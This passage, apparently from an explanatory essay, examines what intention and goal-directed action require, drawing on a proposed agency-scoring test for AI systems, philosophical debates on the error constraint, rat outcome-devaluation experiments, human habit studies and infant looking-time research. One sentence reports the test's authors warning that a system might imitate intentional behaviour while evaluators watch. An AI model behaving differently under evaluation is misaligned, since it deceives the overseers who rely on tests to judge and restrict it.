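The last column uses "goal" in the broad sense, in which a bacterium can have one. Purpose is close to what Nagel called persistence. The test scores it separately from volition and temporal commitment. Similarly, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which a system can resemble an agent, along with others such as autonomy and temporal coherence. Temporal commitment also includes persistence, but returning to a plan after an interruption is closer to what Bratman had in mind. Coherence covers his requirement that means fit ends, and also requires a system's explanations to match what it does.

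The counterfactual definitions of intent also require foresight, since an agent cannot act for the sake of an outcome that it does not expect its action to affect. Intent does not require volition, however. A soldier who digs a hole because a sergeant told him to has shown no initiative, but he certainly intends to dig. Chiappetta and Mahari still have a good reason to measure volition, because high volition makes a system harder to supervise.

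The overall score, which is the average of the five, places the system in one of five levels. A score below 1 is level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. A thermostat keeps to one temperature all winter, so a generous evaluator might give it full marks for purpose and temporal commitment and zero for the other three. Its average would be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, which is level 1. Chiappetta and Mahari's own example is an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. They score it at about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses.

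Averaging lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on the other four dimensions would average 3.2 and also reach level 3, though it could not intend any result of its actions. Such a system may be unlikely, because it is hard to carry out long plans without anticipating anything. Chiappetta and Mahari also recommend looking at the separate scores when deciding how to restrict a system. They describe the test as an unvalidated proposal with provisional thresholds, and they warn that a system might imitate intentional behaviour while evaluators are watching.

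Chiappetta and Mahari's test also rates a system's abilities across many tasks, whereas the counterfactual definitions concern a particular act. If the contract assistant deletes a clause and its client loses money, a score of 3.0 does not show whether it deleted the clause to shorten the contract or to favour the other side. To find out, someone would have to ask whether it would still have deleted the clause if the contract had already been short enough.

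## Could an agent that cannot fail still intend anything?

A torpedo that could never miss would still be directed at ships, but intention may be more demanding. Suppose a woman intends to post a letter before the six o'clock collection. She can fail in at least three ways:

- The world prevents the result. She reaches the box at ten to six, but the van came early.
- Her execution slips. She is holding two envelopes and drops the wrong one into the box.
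- She does not take the means to her own end. She knows that she has to leave by a quarter to six, and she stays on the sofa.

Only staying on the sofa looks irrational. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, says that someone who trips over his knotted shoelaces may be clumsy or ignorant, but not irrational. Slips need not come from a false belief either. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, quotes J. L. Austin's example of someone who hears the order "Right turn" and turns left, although he is paying attention and knows his right from his left.

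### Never failing and being unable to fail

A woman who has stirred her tea every day for thirty years without a mishap has never failed, but she could. To see whether that possibility matters, we can remove it and leave everything else alone. Suppose a guardian watches her. If her hand slipped he would steady it, and if the spoon broke he would replace it, but he never has to do anything. Once she sets out to stir her tea, she cannot fail. Yet she picks up the spoon for the same reason and moves it in the same way as she would without him. It is hard to believe that she intends to stir her tea only on the days when he is out. (Harry Frankfurt used a similar stand-by figure in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided doing.)

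The guardian makes failure impossible in practice but not in principle, since he might be careless one day. Some outcomes could not fail to occur in any circumstances. For example, nobody can intend seven to be prime, but this is better explained by the fact that seven would be prime whatever anyone did than by the impossibility of failure. The tea stays unstirred unless the woman decides to stir it, so she can intend to stir it even though she is certain to succeed if she acts.

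The guardian protects her against bad luck and slips, but she can still fail by staying on the sofa. The best-known argument that agents must be able to fail is about failures of this kind.

### A rule that nobody could break

The philosopher Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, asks why people ought to take the means to their ends. She argues that the tradition descending from David Hume cannot explain how this rule guides anyone. In outline:

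1. A rule guides a person only if she could fail to follow it.
2. Suppose a person's end is just whatever she most wants at the time, as her behaviour shows.
3. Then whatever she does serves her end, and nothing could count as failing to take the means to it.
4. So, on that view, the rule guides nobody.

Finlay reports Korsgaard's example of a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. If her end was whatever she most wanted at that moment, then her end was to avoid the ride, and she achieved it. Korsgaard thinks the woman did something other than what she willed.

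A scene in *The Little Prince* makes the first step attractive, but it relies on the sun, which is a poor example of an agent under a rule. A king promises to command a sunset, but only at the hour when the sun will set anyway, so his command is idle. But the sun also cannot understand the king, so his command would not guide it even if it could stay up.

Korsgaard also holds that willing an end includes taking the means to it, which makes it puzzling how anyone could will an end and not take the means. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), she answers that some attempts at willing fail by willing's own standards. In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (2017), Pauer-Studer tries to solve the same problem for moral rules by distinguishing rules that make an activity what it is from rules that regulate it.

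We need another premise to conclude that intention requires the possibility of failure, namely that nobody intends an end unless the rule about means guides her. Someone might defend this premise by arguing that to intend an end is to commit oneself to the means, and that it must be possible to break a commitment.

Finlay agrees that a rule must be breakable, but he denies that anyone can break this one. He first looks for a reasonable version of it. The rule cannot require people to succeed in taking the means, because of the man with the shoelaces. It also cannot require them to intend the means no matter what they are. If a man can only give his wife a sapphire ring by stealing one, he should give up the idea. So the rule must be that anyone who intends an end, and believes that some action is necessary for it, ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

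In Finlay's view nobody can violate this requirement, because intending an end just is intending to act so as to bring it about. He imagines wanting to avoid stepping on a kitten in the dark and believing he has to turn on the light to see it. The light will also startle the fish. He does not intend to startle them, because he takes no account of whether he does when he plans. But he does keep track of the light in his planning for as long as he thinks he needs it, and Finlay says this is all it takes to intend to turn it on.

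The usual counterexample is a smoker who resolves to give up and then has another cigarette. If he resolved only to give up at some point, one more cigarette is compatible with that. If he resolved never to smoke after midnight and then smokes at one, Finlay cannot imagine that he still intends to keep that resolution. He has dropped it, changed it, or is rationalizing, for example by telling himself that it is not yet midnight in the Pacific time zone.

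This is more convincing about the smoker than about the woman on the sofa. At fourteen minutes to six she may sincerely say that she is going to post the letter, and be annoyed with herself for not having moved. Finlay could reply that she thinks she can still make it if she runs, and often that will be true. But if she knows she has to leave now and still sits there for a few seconds, it seems natural to say that she has not changed her mind but is failing to act on her intention.

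We can make progress on intention without settling whether someone can intend an end but not the means she thinks necessary. If Finlay is right that nobody can, people still intend things all the time, so intention doesn't require the ability to fail in this way. Even if Korsgaard is right that human beings can fail in this way, it doesn't follow that every being with intentions must be able to.

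### Three versions of the error constraint

The thesis that an agent can be subject to a principle only if the agent could violate it is called the error constraint. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separates versions of it, which Fix quotes. They differ in what an agent's being subject to a principle requires:

- **Logical version:** there is some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it.
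- **Weak imperatival version:** there is such an action and the agent could do it, for whatever reason.
- **Strong imperatival version:** the agent could do it, and her doing it would be a genuinely practical error, not one that comes from a fault in her theoretical reasoning.

Someone might always do what she believes necessary for her ends, but sometimes reason badly about what that is and go to the wrong postbox. She is subject to the rule about means on the weak version but not on the strong one. Someone who cannot make even that mistake is subject to the rule only on the logical version, because staying on the sofa would break it, even though she could never stay there. "Post the letter or don't post it" is not a rule on any version, because nothing would break it.

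Lavin rejects the strong version, partly because it creates a problem for philosophers who, like Korsgaard, try to derive the principles of action from what it is to be an agent. If the ability to violate a principle is as much a part of being an agent as the ability to follow it, then being an agent does not commit anyone to following it.

Another is that perfect rationality seems possible. A person might acquire a character that led her to act correctly every time, and not by accident. The strong version has the strange implication that the principles would stop applying to her once she had mastered them.

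Lavin also thinks a weaker claim can preserve what is plausible in the constraint, namely that every kind of practical thought may have its own kind of defect. The claim that everyone who thinks in that way must be liable to the defect goes further.

Fix tries to rescue the strong version by changing what "could" means. Tripping is something that can happen to a person because she can walk, not a second skill. Gilbert Ryle similarly called the possibility of misspelling a liability, not another competence. If error is a liability, being an agent can still consist in being able to follow the principle, which answers Lavin's first objection.

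Fix answers the second by arguing that even a perfectly rational human being can err. She might build a sandcastle further up the beach than the sea has ever come, only for an underwater volcano to send a wave over it before she has finished. This shows that people can always fail, but not in the way that mattered to Korsgaard, because the builder did not abandon what she had resolved to do. She was unlucky, and no rule about taking means could have helped her avoid a volcano that nobody knew about. Fix dismisses the case of a being that knows and controls everything, saying that it could have no capacities at all, but he gives little argument for this.

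### A will that always does as it should

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described such a being, a holy will, which necessarily wills what it should. He held that no imperatives apply to it, because "ought" has no place where the will agrees with the law of its own accord. The same law applies to us, but we experience it as a command because we might disobey. Korsgaard, as quoted by Fix, goes further and holds that even a perfectly rational will cannot be guided by reason unless it is "capable of resisting reason".

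Suppose a being with a holy will learns of a famine and sends grain because people are hungry. If they had been ill, it would have sent medicine, and if someone else had been certain to feed them, it would have kept the grain. By the counterfactual definitions of intent, it intends to feed them. It never has to overcome reluctance and needs no orders, which is a good reason to deny that it obeys commands, but not to deny that it has intentions.

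A holy will does not have to be all-powerful, so the ships carrying the grain could still sink. It is harder to say whether an all-powerful being could intend anything. It might achieve its aims instantly and without using any means, and Fix reports that Lavin thinks central features of human agency are incompatible with divine perfection. But then the obstacle would be that the being's activity resembled action so little, rather than simply that it could not fail.

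The error constraint may still be true of morality. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, bases the constraint on what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. It argues that neither Wittgenstein's ideas about rules nor the importance of being able to do otherwise can justify the constraint. Perhaps it makes no sense to demand decency from someone who could never disappoint us. But this argument does not extend to intentions in general, because planning to visit Vienna, for example, doesn't involve making such a demand on anyone.

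### Trying

Someone might also argue that acting intentionally involves trying, and that people can only try to do things they might fail to do. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarked that he does not usually *try* to raise his arm when he raises it. On this view, people try only when they meet or expect resistance, as when a sleeve has caught on a chair.

Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby argued that trying is always present. An onlooker watching the woman who raises her hand for no further reason might wrongly believe that a drug may have paralysed her arm. He would expect her to try to raise it, and when her hand went up, he would have been right that she would try and wrong only about the danger of failure. His mistake makes no difference to what she does, so she would also be trying if he were not there. Saying that she tried sounds odd when nobody doubts that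 she can raise her hand. Paul Grice's work on conversation explains why, since a remark can be true and still mislead people by suggesting that there was some difficulty.

An agent can try to move without moving. Finlay mentions a creature that does not know it has lost a limb and tries to move it. William James reported a patient with no feeling in his limbs. If the patient tried to move a limb he could not see while someone held it still, he thought he had moved it.

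Neither view gives a reason to think that intention requires the possibility of failure. If Wittgenstein is right, people often act intentionally without trying. If O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby are right, people always try when they act intentionally, but trying does not imply that they might fail, since the onlooker only thought that the woman might fail.

### What the agent believes about her chances

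Grice's lecture *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971) is about what a person must believe to intend something. He imagined a man who baffles his friend by saying that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, but that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. The man should have said that he hoped to go, or intended to go if he was free. Grice concluded that someone who intends to do something must be sure of doing it.

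Davidson's counterexample was a man who presses hard as he writes, in order to make ten carbon copies. He is not at all confident that the last one is legible, but if it is, he has made ten copies intentionally. Grice could fairly reply that the man was aiming at ten without being set on it, as Bratman's video-game player aims at each target. But Grice's condition is also too strict for settled plans. The traveller intends to go, though she knows in March that she might be ill in June and not get there. She could say that she intends to go if she is well, if the trains run and so on, but Davidson pointed out that no finite list covers everything that might stop her.

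It is harder to intend something while believing it impossible. Finlay quotes John Broome's view that a person cannot form an intention unless there is something she could start that she believes would lead to her carrying it out. A father who is certain that he cannot lift a car may heave at it to show his small son that it won't move. He intends to heave and to convince his son, but he does not intend to lift the car. People who tried to square the circle could intend to do it because they thought it was possible. Someone who does not yet see a way to achieve an end can still be committed to it. Korsgaard describes such a person's will as indefinite, in that she would do whatever she legitimately could if she knew what that was.

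So it may be impossible to intend what one thinks one has no chance of achieving, but being certain of success does not rule out intention. On Grice's view, an agent who knows that she cannot fail is in the best position to intend, since she has every reason to be sure. The woman with the guardian knows only that she will succeed if she sets out to stir her tea, so she still has to decide whether to stir it. Some philosophers object that a being who already knew everything she was going to do would have nothing left to deliberate about, but that objection does not apply to her.

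### Thinking of the number seven

A woman decides to think of the number seven. She cannot decide this without having seven in mind, so by the time she has decided, she is already thinking of it. No bad luck or slip can then stop her from doing what she decided to do.

The best argument that this is intent without possible failure is that it has so many other features of an intentional action. She could have decided on four, and she may have had a reason for choosing seven, perhaps that a friend doing a trick asked her to think of a number and seven is her favourite. The guardian example has already shown that a person can act intentionally when nothing could go wrong between her decision and the result, and here there is no room between the two for anything to go wrong.

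The best opposing argument is that her decision came too late to produce the thought. To decide on seven, she first had to think of it, and she had not decided to do that. Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that people do not choose the particular content of their thoughts, and can only set their minds to a question and wait for something to come. If she had considered seven and then decided on four, she would still have thought of seven.

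That argument seems to me decisive only about the momentary thought.

She did not bring about the thought intentionally by deciding on a number, because it would have occurred whichever number she decided on. For the same reason, no one can intend seven to be prime. The fact that she could not fail is not what rules out intention here.

Keeping seven in mind for ten seconds is different, because it depends on her decision. She can also fail at it, since her mind may wander after four seconds.

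Suppose instead that she has both four and seven in mind and picks seven as her number for the trick. This too depends on her, because seven was not her number until she picked it. She cannot pick seven and find that she has picked four, although she may later forget her number or say the wrong one aloud. A critic could rightly say that picking is only deciding, and that she did not intend to pick seven before she picked it, but people also raise a hand without having planned to. She picked a number because her friend asked her to, and she settled on seven because she likes it. This is a good case of doing something intentionally with no possibility of failing at it.

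An agent can achieve some goals just by adopting them. A retired man who is unhappy that he has no aims in life might resolve to have at least one. He then has an aim and has already achieved it. Resolving may well have been an intentional act, but the aim cannot direct anything he does afterwards. For that he would need a further aim, such as learning Greek.

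## How do experimenters tell goal-directed action from habit?

A rat cannot tell experimenters why it presses a lever for food, so they have to work out from its behaviour whether it has an aim. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. Or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, whether or not the rat wants the food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of switching on a light. Someone may do it because she needs light to read by, or automatically on walking into a dark room, and the automatic movement may persist even after the switch has broken.

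Many early learning theorists thought all animal learning was automatic. Edward Thorndike argued in 1911 that reward strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response, so an animal can learn a response without knowing what it brings about. But Edward Tolman thought animals learn to expect outcomes. Nelson reports that the dispute made little progress until experimenters found ways to test the two views against each other.

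*GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) summarises two criteria for goal-directed action that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990. The desire criterion requires evidence that the agent wants the outcome, and the belief criterion requires evidence that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome. Okasha reports that Dickinson later restated them in a more testable form. The action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and on the causal relation between action and reward. An experimenter can therefore change what the animal wants, or what its action achieves, and see whether it acts differently. These criteria are for the narrow sense of "goal-directed", which requires a mental representation of the goal.

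### Making the food unwanted

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed what rats wanted. This kind of experiment is called outcome devaluation, and theirs had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing, either on separate days or in alternation with the first.
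2. The experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group this was the food they had pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

In the third stage, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than the control group did. If reward had only strengthened a link between the lever and pressing, a later aversion to the food should not have weakened that link. The rats apparently remembered which food the lever produced and no longer wanted it.

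The final stage has to leave out the food, because otherwise a rat could press, get disgusting pellets and simply learn to stop. The control group is needed because an aversion to any food might have made rats less active in general. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the aversions in the two groups were about equally strong.

In the 1981 experiment, the experimenters produced the aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, in association with eating the pellets. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer of them (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

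Balleine and colleagues then applied the method to a two-step sequence of actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, or to do so in the opposite order. In one 30-minute session the reward was sugar solution instead. Eight rats had the injection immediately afterwards, and the other eight had it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown does not put rats off the sugar. The groups had acted at similar rates during the session, with those injected immediately averaging 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute, and the others 5.5 and 6.5.

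The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had received immediate injections performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often. It seems odd that an animal that has developed an aversion to sugar would reduce only one of the two actions that produce it.

In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues injected all the rats immediately and then let half of them taste the sugar again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water, but they performed the second action just as much. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on what rats have learned about the sugar's value by tasting it. The second action, which comes just before the reward, is more directly subject to the kind of conditioning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal.

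A rat may therefore keep working for a devalued food because it has not yet discovered its dislike for the food, and experimenters could mistake this for habit. Similarly, a man who fell ill after eating oysters might book a table at another oyster bar the next week and discover that the smell turns his stomach only when the plate arrives. He still booked the table in order to eat oysters. Experimenters could also make the opposite mistake, because a rat may do less of something just before the reward without any change in its goal.

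Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rats must taste a devalued food again before they cut back on the action that earned it. Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back without the extra taste. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without pushing a panel. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to push a panel after pressing the lever, so pressing was not the last step before reaching the food.

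### Giving the reward away

Experimenters can also leave the reward as attractive as before but arrange that pressing a lever no longer makes it more likely. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. He set the probability of water in each second, both after a press and without one. At first, pressing made water much more likely. When he moved the rats to conditions in which pressing made less difference, made no difference, or made water less likely, they pressed less.

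*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a later version with 20-minute sessions. In any second when a rat presses, it has a 1-in-20 chance of getting a food pellet. The experimenters then give it the same chance in every second when it does not press.

| | Pellets expected with no free food | Pellets expected with free food |
|---|---|---|
| Rat presses in 300 of the seconds | 15 | 60 |
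| Rat never presses | 0 | 60 |

With free food, the rat gains nothing by pressing, but the lever still works, and each press is as likely to bring a pellet as before. Hammond made the same point about his rats, which pressed less when water became equally likely without pressing, although a press was still as likely to produce water as at the start.

This resembles the counterfactual test of intent, but the rat has to learn from experience that pressing makes no difference. In the formal test, we can stipulate what the agent knows.

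Free food might reduce pressing for other reasons, such as the rat being less hungry or busy eating. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* deals with this by using two actions, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate pellets, in separate sessions. The rats get the same type of free pellet in both sessions. If it is chocolate, working for chocolate becomes pointless, but the rats must still work for grain. A rat that is merely full or distracted should do less of both actions.

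In a harsher version, called an omission schedule, the rat gets food by not pressing, and pressing delays or prevents the food. Nelson reports that this can greatly reduce pressing. But a rat that keeps pressing is not necessarily acting from habit. It may have had weeks of evidence that pressing brings food, and it might reasonably need more than a few sessions to give up that belief.

### When rats keep pressing

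Christopher Adams had reported a different result in 1980, the year before his paper with Dickinson. According to Nelson, Adams gave rats five days of training with sucrose pellets and then made them averse to the pellets. When pressing produced nothing, these rats pressed as much as rats without the aversion. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less, which showed that the aversion was real.

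Experimenters call such pressing a habit and usually attribute it to long practice. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the standard view that rats act for the outcome after limited training but not after overtraining on the same response.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether the amount of practice determines when an action becomes a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that heavily trained rats still pressed less for devalued food, and their behaviour even seemed to become more goal-directed with training. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days and, by an overall measure, remained equally sensitive to the value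 of the reward. A practised sequence can therefore become automatic without becoming a habit in this sense.

The way pressing earns food may help to explain the difference. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. On a ratio schedule, the food depends on the number of presses. If an interval schedule makes food available about once a minute for half an hour, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets nearly 30 pellets, and one that presses 40 times a minute gets hardly any more. On a ratio schedule where one press in 20 earns a pellet, the slower rat gets 15 and the faster one 60. A rat on a ratio schedule therefore keeps getting evidence that its pressing matters, while a rat that presses steadily on an interval schedule gets very little.

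Nelson suggests that habits form as the overall relation between behaviour and reward becomes predictable. In his experiments, rats developed habits as their rate of pressing became stable. When he disrupted well-practised pressing by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a similar effect from making rewards less reliable. In the last three training sessions, rats could earn food during every presentation of one signal but only half the presentations of another. Pressing during the unreliable signal became goal-directed.

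Still, predictability may not explain everything. In another experiment, overtrained rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another in daily sessions. Their lever pressing did not depend on whether they had just eaten their fill of the food it earned, but their chain pulling did. Evidently, the same rat can have both a habit and a goal-directed action after similar training, so these terms apply to particular behaviours rather than to the whole animal.

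A habit can also be persistent in Nagel's sense. Suppose an overtrained rat climbs over a block of wood to reach the lever, or pushes harder when the lever is stiff. It is compensating for disturbances that would have prevented the food from arriving. If it then leaves the food uneaten, and would have done the same knowing the food was nasty, its behaviour is persistent with respect to getting food but does not depend on wanting it.

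### Habits in people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it has recently closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he turns toward another door. Nelson quotes a participant in a diary study who meant to get the car out but stopped on the back porch to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket.

Unlike a rat that presses for food it dislikes, the professor still wants what he is trying to get, which is entry to the building. His mistake is that he walks to this door although he knows it no longer leads inside. He might steer round a parked bicycle on the way, so his walking is directed at the door in the broad sense, but at that moment it does not depend on his belief about how to reach his office.

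Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show in the laboratory that long practice produces habits, even though such slips make that result natural to expect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits experimentally. Four laboratories later jointly ran a preregistered experiment that varied the amount of training, and found no statistical evidence that more training produced stronger habits.

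Even when a test seems to detect habit, the behaviour can have another explanation. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that de Wit and others had used to identify habits in people. Alternative tests consistently showed that people knew about the outcomes, and this knowledge could have controlled behaviour that looked habitual. If so, their errors did not show that they were responding without regard to the outcome.

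Habits may be easier to find when people have less attention to spare. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could hold back trained responses when a signal announced an outcome that had lost its value. Half of them also had to keep other information in mind during the test. Both groups made slips, but the group with the extra task made more. This fits Wood and colleagues' imagined example of a professor who thinks about a research project as he walks.

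The failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory are evidence against the claim that repetition alone reliably turns people's actions into habits. They are weaker evidence that people have no habits, because participants have reason to concentrate and experiments can't easily reproduce years of using the same door. Researchers also disagree partly because they use the word "habit" differently. Health psychologists often ask people how automatic their behaviour feels, while researchers who study skills measure speed. A pianist's scales can be fast and feel automatic, but if she stops at once when someone asks for quiet, her playing is not a habit by the devaluation test.

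Hommel rejects the division into two systems. He proposes that several criteria, including bodily needs, lasting ambitions and a task someone has just given us, compete to determine which action we select. The professor's walk might then be a failed compromise among these criteria rather than a habit independent of his goals. But we still need to distinguish what he did from what he would have done if he had been attending to his errand.

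### A hand in front of a matchbox

Experimenters can't make infants ill to test whether they still want a toy. The psychologist Jean Piaget looked for the moment when a child first removes an obstacle to reach something. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, first published in 1936, he described holding a matchbox behind his hand and offering it to his son Laurent. At seven months, Laurent struck Piaget's hand aside and took the box.

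Piaget thought Laurent's moving the hand to get the matchbox was stronger evidence of goal-directed action than a baby's repeated shaking of a rattle. The baby may first make the noise by accident and then repeat the movement because the noise was interesting, in which case the goal appears only after the action that achieves it. Laurent wanted the matchbox before he moved the hand, and moving the hand was useful to him only as a way to get the box.

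But a single success does not prove this. A baby might enjoy hitting hands, or might hit any hand that comes close and then notice the box. Piaget's criterion therefore needs comparisons like those in the rat experiments. Experimenters would need to test whether the baby also hits the hand when nothing is behind it, and whether he leaves it alone when he has lost interest in the box.

The psychologist Peter Willatts later studied a similar problem, in which a toy lay out of reach on the far end of a cloth. An infant who plays with the cloth may bring the toy closer by accident, so Willatts looked not only at whether infants obtained the toy but also at whether they watched it while they pulled and grasped it promptly. Behaviour with all these signs became more common between about six and eight months, which roughly agrees with Piaget's estimate of when such behaviour begins.

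Removing an obstacle is good evidence of means-end structure, because the child does one thing in order to do another. But it is a poor requirement for intent in general. A woman can raise her hand intentionally with nothing in the way, and a child who reaches straight for a matchbox may want it just as much as Laurent did. If no one put a hand in front of the box, an observer using Piaget's criterion would miss any intent the child had.

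### Does a goal require causal knowledge?

Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria. Okasha accepts that some animals act from something like beliefs and desires, but he thinks requiring causal knowledge is too strict. He cites Peter Carruthers, as well as Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, as making the same objection. An animal that can learn that its reward now depends on a different action may be able to reason, "If I did this, I would get that." Okasha argues that an animal could act on a desire and a belief without being able to reason this way.

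When a predator approaches its young, the piping plover, a small shorebird, drags a wing as if it were broken and leads the predator away. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau found that the display is highly sensitive to the intruder's position and movement, and argued that the bird wants to lead the intruder away from the chicks. Suppose she is right, but no plover could ever learn to use a different display if predators stopped following the old one. The display would then not be goal-directed by Dickinson's criterion, but it still might be by Okasha's.

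The thermostat illustrates the point of Dickinson's requirement. If someone turns its dial from 20 °C down to 15 °C, the boiler stays off in a room at 18 °C. The thermostat responds to the new setting without retraining, so in that respect it passes a crude devaluation test. But if someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat's contact still closes when the room is cold, however often this fails to produce heat. Requiring some sensitivity to what an action achieves would exclude such devices. Okasha could also exclude them by denying that a dial setting is anything like a desire, but he would then need another way to tell when an animal has a desire.

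Researchers also disagree about whether rats that pass the tests have causal knowledge. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to treating a lever press as an intervention, meaning an action by which an animal deliberately changes what happens next, and then citing it as evidence that the rat understands causes, because this assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. Hammond's results are better evidence because his rats tracked the difference that pressing made, but these results might show only that rats are sensitive to how often two things occur together.

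With people, experimenters can test whether someone anticipates an outcome before acting. Hommel describes studies in which people began an action sooner if its expected effect matched it in location or meaning. The effect had not yet happened when they began, so they must have represented it in advance. This supports the idea that people select actions partly by their expected outcomes, though it does not show that they wanted those outcomes.

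Okasha suggests that an animal's behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, so some judgement will always be necessary. That judgement can easily go wrong, as it did with the spider *Portia*, whose detours look planned but result from a simple rule of following horizontal lines. Okasha takes the example from Louise Barrett, who argues that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour by exploiting regularities in the surroundings. If the branches the spider can walk along usually look like horizontal lines, following such lines will often lead it to its prey without a map of the route.

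An experimenter could test whether a spider plans its route or applies a rule of following horizontal lines by offering it two routes, one with clear horizontal lines that ends in a gap and one that looks broken but leads to the prey. A spider that had planned its route would take the second, while one that followed lines would take the first, even if it had seemed to study the ground carefully.

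*Portia* may have a goal even if it does not plan its route. Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, describes planning as thinking in advance about what to do, and how and when to do it. She treats this as narrower than goal-directed behaviour. Someone following signs to a station, for example, may be going there to catch a train without having planned the route. The rule about horizontal lines explains how the spider gets round an obstacle, but not why it sets off. To find out whether it hunts because it wants the prey, experimenters would have to make one kind of prey unpleasant to it and see whether it still began a detour to reach that prey.

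## What makes observers see a goal in a movement?

People who watch *Portia* go round an obstacle tend to see a plan, although a simple rule explains the detour. Psychologists have studied which features of a movement create such impressions by asking adults to describe what they see and measuring how long infants look.

### Two triangles and a circle

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that were moved a short distance between exposures.

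Thirty-four women students watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a girl, she hides in a room, and the couple escape while the loser smashes the walls in a rage. The exception wrote almost entirely about shapes, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end.

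Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 viewers, to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-three said that the circle went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Their agreement shows how far the film determines which goals people see, but not how readily people see goals unprompted.

A third group, of 44, had the same instruction but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more and some of the roles changed. If one shape runs up to another and stops, and the other then moves off, viewers see the first shape hit the second. Running the film backwards swaps the two, so that the small triangle hits the large one. The door's role did not change, however. Viewers always thought that a shape was moving the door, probably because the shapes also move by themselves and the door does not.

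The same movement can also suggest different goals. When two shapes move in single file, viewers may see the back one as chasing or the front one as leading. In Heider and Simmel's comparison, we see a dog running behind a rabbit as chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one as following it. A circle that enters a house might be hiding or looking for something, and viewers decide which from what happens before and after.

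The film shows that people's attributions depend on the motion, but it changes too many things at once to isolate a single cue. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers have kept using the original film. Some later results may therefore depend on its particular plot.

### Jumping over nothing

Experiments with infants isolate cues better. Many use habituation, in which an infant sees one event repeatedly until she loses interest. The experimenters then change something and time how long she looks. If she looks longer at one change than at another, they infer that she found that change newer or more surprising.

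In 1995 Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with animated shapes. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another shape, until they lost interest.
2. The experimenters took the obstacle away.
3. The infants then saw the circle either jump exactly as before or go straight to the other shape.

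The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, the opposite of what would be expected if they had noticed only movements. For a control group, the obstacle had stood beyond the goal from the start, so the circle had never needed to jump (Liu and Spelke, 2016). Those infants showed no special interest in the later jump. The obstacle evidently made the difference by making the jump a sensible way to reach the other shape.

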